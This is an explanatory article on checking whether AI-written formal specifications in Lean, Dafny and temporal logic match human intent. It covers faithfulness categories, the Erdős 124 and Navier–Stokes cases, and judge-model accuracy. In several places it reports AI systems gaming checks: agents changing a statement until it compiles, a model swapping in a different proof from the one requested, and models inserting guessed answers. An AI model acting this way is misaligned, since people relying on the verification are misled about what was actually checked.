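# Checking whether AI-written formal specifications mean what people intended

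## Formal statements and what a proof checker leaves unchecked

A formal specification is a statement in a logic whose rules fix exactly what each sentence means. It might describe a mathematical fact, what a program should return, or how a machine should behave over time. Once a statement has this form, a computer can check whether a given proof establishes it or whether a given program satisfies it. But people usually start from ordinary language, so somebody has to translate. Large language models now do much of this translation, which researchers call autoformalization.

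A correct proof of the wrong statement is of little use, so people also need to check that the translation from words to a formula preserves what the author meant. Researchers have done this by asking a second model to judge the translation, turning the formula back into English, running it on test cases, comparing it with independent translations, questioning the author and consulting experts. Proposals to prove that AI-controlled systems are safe depend on the same kind of translation, because somebody has to write the formal safety specification that the proof uses. If that specification leaves out a way the system could harm people, the system can be dangerous even when the proof is correct.

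### A theorem, a postcondition and a temporal rule

Lean is a programming language and also a proof assistant, that is, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. Taylor's own main reason for using it is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already in Lean. A short theorem, adapted from the tutorial by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (2026), *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, looks like this:

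```
theorem gm_le_am (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2
```

In English, the statement is that for any two non-negative real numbers x and y, the square root of their product is at most half their sum. The brackets hold the variables and the assumptions, which are labeled `hx` and `hy`. The claim follows the last colon. A proof would come next, but the author can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. A statement can therefore compile, meaning that Lean accepts it as well formed, before anyone has proved it.

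Programmers more often write postconditions, which are conditions that a program's output must meet. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, starts from the request "remove duplicates" for a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single copy of each number. Another wants every repeated number gone, which leaves [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri writes the second reading as two lines of Python, which with other variable names are:

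```
assert all(items.count(v) == 1 for v in output)
assert all(v in output for v in items if items.count(v) == 1)
```

The two lines require that every value in the output occurred exactly once in the input, and that every value that occurred exactly once in the input is in the output. This settles which reading the user meant. But the lines also accept [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate, because neither limits how often a value may appear in the output. This mistake is easy to make and hard to see, even in an example meant to remove an ambiguity.

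Temporal logic is for statements about time. Its most common version, linear temporal logic, goes back to Amir Pnueli in 1977 and adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A rule for a machine with a stop button might be:

```
always (pressed → eventually stopped)
```

The formula requires that whenever someone is pressing the button, the machine is at rest then or later. It accepts or rejects a whole trace, a record of how the system's variables change over time. It accepts a trace in which the machine runs for an hour after the press and then halts, since "eventually" sets no deadline. Under the standard definition of "until", `locked until stopped` requires the guard to stay locked until the blade stops and also requires the blade to stop at some point, which the English instruction "keep the guard locked until the blade stops" does not.

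### What a proof assistant guarantees

Lean checks proofs with a small core program called the kernel. Users and AI systems build proofs with tactics, which are commands that automate steps of reasoning. Each tactic must produce a proof object for the kernel to check, so bugs in tactics do not endanger Lean's soundness, according to its reference manual. As Lee (2026) writes in *(auto)formalization, but why*, an accepted proof establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions in use.

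Kernels have had bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of an error in its kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example. He adds that a week-old version of the main independent checker had accepted the same file because of an unrelated bug.

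The developers responded with more checkers, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes four of them. One, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, provided that set theory is consistent. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how the Lean community used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Anyone who doubts a Lean proof today does better to examine the statement than the kernel.

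Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of a bad statement that compiles. It renders Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. Fermat's claim concerned positive integers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. A working kernel will not accept a proof of it, and anyone who tries to write one will probably discover why.

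Other mistakes stay hidden. Lecture notes from a mini-course in Hanoi, VIASM (2026), take the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd and replace the assumption "p is greater than 2" with "p equals 4". No prime equals 4, so the theorem's conditions can never be met. This makes the theorem vacuously true and its proof trivial. The kernel therefore exposes a mistranslation only if the mistake makes the statement unprovable. Lean's manual describes a check as meaningful only for someone who believes that the formal statement matches its intended informal meaning.

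### What an SMT solver guarantees

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula about things such as integers, arrays or true-or-false variables and searches for values that make it true. It returns such values, reports that none exist, or stops without an answer. Engineers can often use the same search to check whether two formulas are equivalent. To compare the speed limits v < 30 and v ≤ 30, an engineer asks for a value of v that satisfies exactly one of them, and the solver returns 30.

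Program verifiers work the same way. A verifier for a language such as Dafny, which lets programmers write postconditions next to the code, builds a formula describing an input on which the program would break its postcondition. If the solver reports that no such input exists, the program meets the postcondition on every input, a far stronger result than any number of passed tests. Solvers are limited to a simple logical language, but this makes them automatic and predictable. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Amazon Web Services runs them a billion times a day in the security controls of its storage service.

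A solver can compare a formula with another formula or with a program, but it cannot check either against an English sentence until somebody translates the sentence, and that translation is the step in question. Lahiri gives an example in Dafny where the translation failed. The program was supposed to return the elements common to two arrays, but a language model wrote a postcondition requiring only that every element of the result appear in both arrays and that no element occur twice. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, so a verifier would correctly certify it.

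### Autoformalization and its pace in 2026

*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and found the same task under several names in mathematics, logic programming, planning and knowledge representation. It defines formalization as transforming an informal expression into a valid expression of a formal reasoning language that is equivalent in meaning by some chosen criterion. Autoformalization is when a computing system does this automatically. In practice, researchers replace the criterion for equivalence with an approximation that a computer can evaluate.

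The term dates from 2018, but the task was close to hopeless until researchers tried large language models on it in 2022. Rute (2024) recalled in the Lean community's chat that the first such system translated about a quarter of competition problems correctly. Meanwhile, experts continued to formalize by hand. Lee mentions two well-known projects: the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which ran from December 2020 to July 2022, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which took more than twenty people ten years.

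By autumn 2026 that scale of effort looked outdated. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports that formalizing research mathematics went from possible to easy in six months. Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, and several collaborators formalized the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, a central result on the equations of fluid flow, in roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines of Lean. A 145-page paper by Armstrong and a colleague took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines.

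The method needs little more than subscriptions to commercial AI models and a machine with enough processors. One agent directs up to twelve others. It first has them draw a dependency graph, a map of which statements follow from which, and then assigns the proofs. A cheap model writes much of the code and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models fix the rest. Before proving starts, the system writes the main theorems and key lemmas in Lean and "freezes" them so that no agent can alter them later. Otherwise, an agent told to produce a proof that compiles could succeed by changing the statement it has to prove.

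Larger projects show the same acceleration. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had just won about £934,000 for five years of work on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Asher (2026) recalls in *Formalize everything, now!* that the plan was to stop once the theorem had been derived from results already known in the 1980s. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had completed the whole proof in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

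### Cheap proofs and expensive statements

This kind of speed depends on feedback. Once a statement is fixed, a model can try one proof after another, and the kernel will accept the valid ones and reject the rest without human help. No comparable check exists for the statement itself, a contrast the VIASM notes also draw. A proposed translation may compile on the first attempt, but compiling is weak evidence that it is right.

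The need to produce code that compiles can even make a translation depart from its source. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true claim about a polynomial with a wrong proof, which factorized x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. The model instead supplied a correct proof using the correct factors, so the Lean code established the claim but did not check the written argument. They found similar gaps between OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations and its formalization. For example, one lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean lemma needs five and so proves something weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, but it does not verify the written proof.

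How much work remains for a human reader depends on the statement. *Asking the Right Question (2026)*, an essay from Stanford, argues that a person checking a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only has to verify that the Lean statement expresses the theorem, which takes dramatically less work than auditing the proof. That is plainly right for Fermat, because the statement is one line long, Mathlib already had a version of it, and Anthropic could use a program to confirm that the two matched.

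But a short statement can depend on many definitions. Xena cites a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Sometimes the right statement is missing altogether. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

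According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that a proof exists. This is reasonable because a mistake in defining one of the exceptional groups would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But a mistake that let too many groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof would be no evidence against it. Program specifications lack even this partial protection, because a programmer can usually write some program to fit a wrong specification, just as either reading of "remove duplicates" is easy to implement.

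For *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026), mathematicians with Lean experience wrote and audited all 341 target statements, and the AI agents had to supply only the proofs and supporting theory.

### Intent, source text and formula

Judging a translation involves the intent as well as the source text and the formula. The intent is what the writer of a requirement wants to be true, whether or not the words express it. The source text is the sentence or document they wrote, and the formula is the formal specification that a person or a model made from it. A formula is faithful if it means the same as the intent, and faithful to the text if it matches only the words.

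Meaning can be lost at either step. In the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the text was clear but the formula did not match it, so a reader who carefully compared the two would find the error. Suppose instead that an engineer writes "the machine must stop after someone presses the button" but has a delay of half a second in mind. The formula with "eventually" translates that sentence fairly, so a reader who compares the two may well approve it, even though the machine may still run for an hour after the button is pressed.

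Mathematicians can often ignore this difference when a theorem is well known, because thousands of people share and can defend its meaning. They cannot always ignore it in their own new results. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that stops to ask the author whenever a statement in a paper can be read in more than one way, since only the author knows what it is meant to express. Requirements for programs and machines nearly always have the same problem, because only the user knows what they are meant to express. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only test of whether a specification is correct, since the intent exists only in the user's head.

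## What it means for a formal statement to match what people intended

A formula divides all possible cases into those it admits and those it forbids. The writer of a requirement also divides them, at least roughly, into those they would accept and those they would not. The formula matches the intent when it admits exactly the cases the writer would accept. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines this match exactly, though the paper is mainly about comparing formulas that a model writes separately.

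### Faithful, too weak, too strong and vacuous

In their example programming exercise, a program takes a list of numbers and must return the last position, counting from 0, where a number is smaller than the one before it. If there is no such position, it must return −1. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the right answer is 1, because the 0 at position 1 follows a 6 and the numbers only rise after that. A case is an input paired with an output, so the set of intended cases includes this list paired with 1 but not the same list paired with −1.

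A formula is faithful if it admits exactly the cases its author intends. It is too weak if it admits a case the author did not intend, and too strong if it forbids a case the author intended. Dai and colleagues call a formula "sound" when it is not too weak and "complete" when it is not too strong, but other papers use these words differently.

For this exercise, a language model often wrote a formula that accepts the right position but also accepts −1 for every list. This formula is too weak, because a program that stops searching one position too early, and so returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], would satisfy it. A formula that accepts only the last position where the numbers fall is too strong, because it rejects the correct answer −1 for [1, 2, 3]. A formula that accepts only positions where the numbers fall, but accepts any of them, is both too strong and too weak. It also rejects −1 for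 [1, 2, 3], and for [3, 2, 1] it accepts 1 as well as the correct answer, 2.

A statement of the form "if A, then B" admits every case in which A is false. If A can never be true, as in the theorem about a prime that equals 4, the statement is vacuous. It admits everything, which is the extreme form of being too weak.

Theorems need a slightly different comparison, because a true theorem rules out nothing that could happen. Bastounis and colleagues give the pair "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both are true, so Lean can prove that each implies the other, yet neither is a translation of the other. It is better to compare which objects a theorem covers and what it claims about them. A theorem is too weak if it covers fewer objects than the author meant or claims less about them, and too strong if it covers more or claims more. The version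 of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zeros was false because it was too strong.

No solver can compare a formal statement with the intended set of cases, because only the user knows which cases belong in that set. If the user wrote the set down as a formula, somebody would have to check whether that formula, too, matched what the user meant. The user can instead supply the set in pieces, by saying whether individual cases are acceptable.

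### A rule for a pedestrian crossing

The same definitions apply to the behavior of a machine. Take a rule for an automated vehicle: "If a pedestrian is on the crossing, the vehicle must come to a stop within 3 seconds and stay stopped until the crossing is clear." Let p mean that a pedestrian is on the crossing and s that the vehicle is stopped. The cases are now traces that record p and s over time, and the intended formula is:

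```
always (p → eventually within 3 s (s and (s weak-until not p)))
```

The innermost part, `s weak-until not p`, keeps the vehicle stopped until no pedestrian is on the crossing, or forever if the crossing never clears. An ordinary "until" would be too strong because it would forbid a trace in which a pedestrian never leaves and the vehicle keeps waiting. The words `s and` require the vehicle to be at rest at some moment within the three seconds, even if the pedestrian has already gone. "Always" applies this requirement at every moment when p is true.

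The formula settles some questions that the English leaves open. It defines "clear" as clear of pedestrians, so a bicycle lying on the crossing does not count as an obstruction. It also allows a waiting vehicle to roll briefly after somebody steps out, as long as the vehicle stops again within three seconds and stays stopped. A stricter author might object to both choices, but we assume that this author means exactly what the formula admits, which makes the formula faithful. The table shows five ways a formula can fail to match that meaning.

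| Fault | Formula in use | What it wrongly allows |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay stopped" is missing | `always (p → eventually within 3 s s)` | A pedestrian takes ten seconds to cross while the vehicle creeps forward, pausing every two seconds |
| "Always" is missing | `p → eventually within 3 s (s and (s weak-until not p))` | The crossing is empty at the start; a pedestrian steps out later and the vehicle never brakes |
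| An impossible condition | `always ((p and v < 0) → eventually within 3 s (s and (s weak-until not p)))` | Anything at all, since the speed v is never negative |
| The duty lapses early | `always (p → eventually within 3 s (s weak-until not p))` | A pedestrian runs across in two seconds and the vehicle never brakes |
| The detector misses wheelchair users | The intended formula | A wheelchair user crosses, p stays false and the vehicle drives on |

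All four altered formulas are too weak. Each admits every trace the intended formula admits, so traces from a vehicle that obeys the intended rule will never reveal the mistake.

The impossible condition could come from a typo. Someone who wants the rule to apply only to moving vehicles might type v < 0 instead of v > 0. The resulting rule is vacuous only because speeds are never negative, and a solver cannot detect this unless that fact is included as an assumption.

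The formula in which the duty lapses early differs from the intended one by two words, `s and`. It is still a reasonable translation of the English, since a reader can take "until the crossing is clear" to end the duty to stop as well as the duty to stay stopped. Somebody who compares it with the sentence may well approve it, even though it doesn't match the intent. The formula that lacks "always", by contrast, contradicts the sentence on any sensible reading. Whoever wrote a real rule may also never have thought about a pedestrian who leaves within three seconds, in which case the intended set has no definite boundary there. The definition from Dai and colleagues requires a definite boundary, so it cannot settle this case until the rule's author decides.

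With the faulty detector, the formula admits exactly the traces of p and s that the author intends, but the connection between p and the street is wrong. An engineer could correctly prove that the vehicle satisfies the formula, and the vehicle could still hit a wheelchair user. Comparing the sentence with the formula cannot reveal this problem, because neither contains an error.

### When the text asks for less than its author wanted

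Mathematicians have seen formal statements differ from what people intended in a well-known list of open problems. In November 2025, Nguyễn announced in the Lean community's chat (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025) that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved Paul Erdős's problem 124 in Lean by itself. Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the statement was correct before anyone "goes crazy".

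The problem starts with a few whole-number bases, each at least 3. Subtracting 1 from each base and adding the reciprocals of the results must give at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer can be written as a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

The answer to Erdős Problem 124 depends on which powers count. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in a library of Lean conjectures, lists two versions as separate theorems. In the version Aristotle solved, the zeroth power of every base, which is 1, counts. In the version Erdős published with three co-authors in 1996, only the k-th and higher powers count, for some k of at least 1, and the bases must have no common factor greater than 1.

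With the 1s allowed, the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose all the powers are listed in increasing order, and let x be any one of them. For each base d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Summing over the bases and using the condition on the reciprocals gives a total of at least x − 1. Each power is therefore at most 1 more than the sum of those before it, so the sums of these powers skip no integer. Without the 1s, the total can fall short of x − 1 by a fixed amount, and this argument fails.

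Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, wrote in the same chat that the proof was correct for a question Erdős had actually asked in two 1997 problem collections. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version and accidentally left out a condition, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him which version he meant. The Lean statement matches the 1997 text, but it is too weak if Erdős meant the harder problem.

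When an AI system works through a long list of problems, it often solves a problem as written but not as intended. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave Aletheia, a research agent at Google DeepMind, 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Mathematicians could grade 200 of its answers as right or wrong. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem that Erdős had probably meant.

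Most of the other 50 went wrong because technical terms such as "convolution" have more than one standard meaning, and nobody had told Aletheia which meanings the website used. In other cases the website or Erdős had omitted or miscopied something. The website copied problem 75 accurately from a paper by Erdős, but his wording was flawed. Feng and colleagues graded arguments written in ordinary language, but they note that formal verification would not have helped.

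Fifty out of 63 can't be taken as the rate at which people or machines misread problems, because a misreading often makes a problem much easier, and an agent that tries 700 problems will mostly solve the easy ones. But the figure does show that a correct solution to a famous open problem is, by itself, a reason to recheck the statement.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

A formalization can also state the right theorem but prove it differently from the written argument. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a lecture for students, treats translating statements and translating proofs as separate tasks. The distinction mattered in a dispute over the most famous AI proof of September 2026.

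The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can, with the fluid's speed growing without bound in a finite time. AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified it in Lean in another 17 hours.

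According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the code repository for the proof, the main theorems are alternatives C and D of the official problem. These alternatives let the solver choose both the fluid's starting motion and a smooth external force. In OpenAI's proof, the fluid starts at rest and such a force acts on it, so the result does not settle what happens to a fluid with no external force.

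This freedom is presumably the "controversial loophole" that, according to Howlett (2026) in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, seems to make the proof eligible for the prize. But Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, as "thrilled that the problem was solved", which is good evidence that the theorem fits what he intended. Mathematicians who hoped to learn about a fluid without outside forces still have no answer.

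The objection from Bastounis and colleagues concerns the steps of the proof. The lemma about undoing a kind of differentiation needs four extra derivatives in the paper and five in Lean. The function is written as a sum of waves, and the operation can enlarge each wave by up to a multiple of its frequency. With four extra derivatives, the terms still shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which in two dimensions is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof reuses a lemma built around fourth powers, so it needs one more derivative.

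Their second example is harder to reconcile. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between two flows. The closest Lean bound also involves how sharply that difference varies in space, and the inequalities in the paper do not turn one bound into the other. Here the paper cites a theorem from the literature, but the Lean proof uses an easier fact instead, so Lean has not checked how the paper uses that theorem.

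Freezing the statement beforehand, as Armstrong's system does, prevents an agent from changing the theorem, but the agent can still switch to a different argument if it finds a mistake or an awkward step.

How much this counts against OpenAI depends on what it claimed. Its repository describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers. If "the results" means the main theorems, that description is accurate, and Bastounis and colleagues do not dispute it. They argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, which is right for anyone who wants to learn from its argument or reuse its lemmas, but they do not say that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply.

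### Why no translator can be perfect

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result. In their informal summary, faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it for all programs.

They imagine a textbook that lists every polynomial with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ, where k is at least 9. The author picks one of them and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which "polynomial = 0" has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is school algebra, but r may not exist, because the equation may have a solution for every n. The argument then goes as follows:

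1. If r does not exist, the remark has no faithful translation, and a trustworthy translator must decline to give one. If r exists, it must translate the remark.
2. The translator must therefore determine, for every polynomial on the list, whether some n leaves the equation without a solution.
3. For every computer program, the list contains a polynomial whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. This follows from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, a famous question about such equations.
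4. The translator must therefore determine, for every program, whether there is an input on which it runs forever.
5. No algorithm can do this, even with a device that solves the halting problem. The device could test one input after another and would find a bad input if one existed. But if the program stops on every input, the search never ends.

More complicated definitions of N can make the question harder still, beyond any fixed level of a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems. A translator that always answered correctly would have to handle every level.

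The opening step is open to question, though the mathematics after it is standard. A translator could write the existence of N into the statement: "there is a smallest such n, and the r defined from it satisfies the identity." If there is no such n, this statement is false. Under Bertrand Russell's 1905 analysis of phrases such as "the present King of France", the author's remark is false too, so the translation is faithful. A translator does not generally need to know whether a sentence is true, since people can write open conjectures in Lean.

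Bastounis and colleagues also want Lean to accept the translation of a whole text, including its definitions and proofs. A proof of the remark would then have to establish that r exists, which may indeed be impossible to decide. But that is the usual difficulty of proving things, and it would arise even if everyone agreed on what the words meant.

The result also concerns a translator that always answers and is never wrong, over an infinite family of texts. It sets no limit on how accurate a system can be on the texts that people actually write. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, which Bastounis and colleagues use, r clearly does not exist, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. The halting problem similarly rules out a perfect program verifier, but engineers still verify programs every day. The theorem does not apply to a translator that may say "I don't know" or ask the author.

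To resolve most ambiguity in ordinary mathematics, a translator needs to know what the writer meant. For example, Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, lists six things that a plain integral sign could mean in Lean. Choosing among them requires no deep computation, and being able to solve the halting problem would not help.

In the textbook example, a translator can define N with Lean's function `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The set is empty for x₁ + x₂ − n, so Lean takes N to be 0 and r to be 1, and it accepts the identity as a theorem about a number that the textbook failed to define. The code follows the English line by line, so a reader who compares them will miss the problem unless they know what `sInf` does with an empty set.

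## Language models as judges, and how often formalizations that compile are wrong

Few authors know Lean well enough to notice a trap like `sInf`, so most projects use another language model, called a judge, to check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the source text. This is the most common check on meaning because it costs little and needs no correct translation to compare against. But a judge can be wrong, so its usefulness depends on its accuracy.

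### How judges work

The simplest judges give a single verdict on the whole statement. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) use a scale from 0 to 10. A statement with the same meaning as the source gets 10, one that is noticeably stronger or weaker gets 7 or 8, and one that lacks a key assumption gets 4 to 6. They accept a statement if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9.

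Other judges assess a formalization part by part. LeanScorer splits a statement into premises and conclusions, has a model score each one, and combines the scores. The judge in *Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) lists the components of the source text and checks whether the formal statement omits any, gets any wrong or adds others.

Researchers have also trained models to act as judges. The first, *FormalAlign* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), averages the probability a fine-tuned model assigns to the formula as a translation of the text with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the text and the formula. The paper creates bad examples by mechanically altering correct formalizations, for instance by changing a constant or replacing = with ≠. CriticLean, a later trained critic with up to 32 billion parameters, gives a verdict on each pair of text and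 formula.

A judge can also compare a formalization with its source phrase by phrase. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this for the benchmark FaithAlign. A model links each phrase of the source to the code that expresses it and labels each link as faithful or unfaithful. A required phrase with no matching code counts as a defect, and a single defect makes the whole statement unfaithful. In one example, a linear algebra textbook defines F early on as either the real or the complex numbers. A published formalization of one of its exercises covers only the complex numbers, so the link from that definition to the symbol ℂ in the code is unfaithful.

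Finally, a judge can diagnose the error. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts mistakes into 28 types. Some concern the mathematical content, such as a wrong quantifier, and others concern the conditions, such as a missing range for a variable. A third group involves rules specific to Lean, such as subtraction of natural numbers, where 3 minus 5 gives 0. The paper's trained model returns a verdict, an error type, the faulty piece of code and a corrected statement.

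### How many compiling statements are wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested translators on 227 statements from four university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. In a single attempt, GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 24% of the statements, and the two judges accepted 20%. When GPT-5.2 worked as an agent that could search Mathlib and retry after reading Lean's error messages, 87% compiled but the judges accepted only 58%. Three people reviewed all 67 statements that had compiled but been rejected, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. At least 27% of the agent's compiling statements were therefore mistranslations.

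The error messages caused much of this. Giving GPT-5.2 access to them and no other tool raised the number of statements that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number the judges accepted from 45 to 127. The number of compiling statements that the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. Among agents with access to error messages, the judges accepted 83% of the statements that took one or two steps and 12% of those that took 19 or more. Harder statements presumably take longer, but a model that cannot get a faithful statement to compile can also change the statement's meaning until it compiles, so a long series of repairs is a reason to check the result carefully.

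One of the agent's errors concerned a theorem about when a complex function g has a logarithm. Part of the condition is that g turns every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version required only that some shrinkable loop exist at the right place. A loop that stays at a single point always qualifies, so this part of the condition had no effect. Both judges identified the mistake and gave the statement 4 out of 10.

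Graduate textbooks are much harder to formalize. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collected about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 of them. The best translator tested on statements produced code that compiled and passed CriticLean for 9.8% of them. On about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best result was 2.6%. The models tested were small or older, so these figures are weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

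Hirtz and colleagues tested their system, Sage, on 175 International Mathematical Olympiad problems that nobody had yet formalized in Lean. Sage divides the translation among several agents and sends each draft back for repair until it compiles and passes Sage's own judge, or the attempts run out. For the final scores, the researchers used a different model as the judge and required it to approve a statement four times out of four.

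| Study and sample | Translator | Compiles | Compiles and passes the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 227 university statements | GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| | GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |
| Patel and colleagues, statements from graduate textbooks | Kimina 7B | 27.3% | 2.3% |
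| | ReForm 8B | 19.0% | 9.8% |
| Hirtz and colleagues, 175 olympiad problems | Qwen3.6-27B, one attempt | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| | Sage, using the same model | 83.4% | 60.0% |

The three studies used different judges, so only rows from the same study can be compared directly.

### Guessed answers

Many competition problems are questions, which a translator must turn into claims to state them as theorems. Given "find n such that 4ⁿ = 64²", it can write that there is exactly one such n, or it can solve the problem and write that n equals 6. A translator that does the second without being given the answer is putting a guess into the formal statement.

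Hirtz and colleagues measured how often models write a guessed answer into the formal statement. They used 300 competition problems, nearly all posed as questions, and did not supply the solutions. When one model wrote the whole translation and revised it using feedback from Lean and a judge, 70.9% of the compiling statements contained a guessed answer. About half of the guesses were false when checked against the official solutions. Without the feedback, the share of compiling statements containing a guess was 72.6%, and explicitly telling the model not to solve the problem only reduced it to 63.0%. Sage reduced it to 2.7% by having a separate agent rephrase the question as a claim before any agent wrote Lean.

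A wrong guess at the answer usually does limited damage, because nobody can prove the resulting theorem. Stating only that an answer exists has a different weakness. Suppose the problem is to determine all numbers with some property, and the formal statement claims that there is a set containing exactly those numbers. This follows the text closely, but a prover can satisfy it by defining the set as "all numbers with the property", which does not give the answer the problem asked for.

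The outside judge made this harder to see by scoring the guessing system above Sage, 55.3% to 50.3%. According to Hirtz and colleagues, 77% of its rejections of Sage's statements were due to a preference for explicit answers.

### Agreement between judges and people

Zhang and colleagues asked an expert to review 70 of the agent's statements that both judges had accepted, and the expert confirmed 67. If the rest have a similar error rate, about six of the 131 accepted statements were wrong, and the judges missed roughly one in ten of the agent's mistranslations.

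They also had three people review 59 statements written by Aristotle, the system that solved the easier version of Erdős Problem 124. The judges agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 of the 59, and the majority confirmed 44 of the judges' 46 approvals. LeanScorer agreed with the majority on only 45 statements, but it ran on an older model, so this does not show that scoring part by part is a worse design.

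The human reviewers also disagreed with each other. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 76% to 91% of Aristotle's statements. Of the 44 statements that the judges approved and all three reviewers scored, the reviewers unanimously accepted 32. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied judges of code summaries and of notes describing code changes, found that when people disagree, combining their votes into one label often makes models seem to match or surpass them. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also looking at statements on which two reviewers agreed. The judges matched the pair 93% to 96% of the time, and the third reviewer did so 80% to 98% of the time. So on university mathematics, the two judges were about as reliable as one more human reviewer.

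Requiring a second judge to agree changed little. Across all the translators, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, so using both was almost the same as using GPT-5.2 alone. *FormalScience* (2026) found a similar pattern with two weaker judges on formalizations of scientific statements. Their verdicts were only weakly correlated, but for the strongest translator, the more lenient judge accepted at least 91% of the statements that the stricter one accepted. Agreement between two judges is not two independent pieces of evidence when one is simply stricter than the other.

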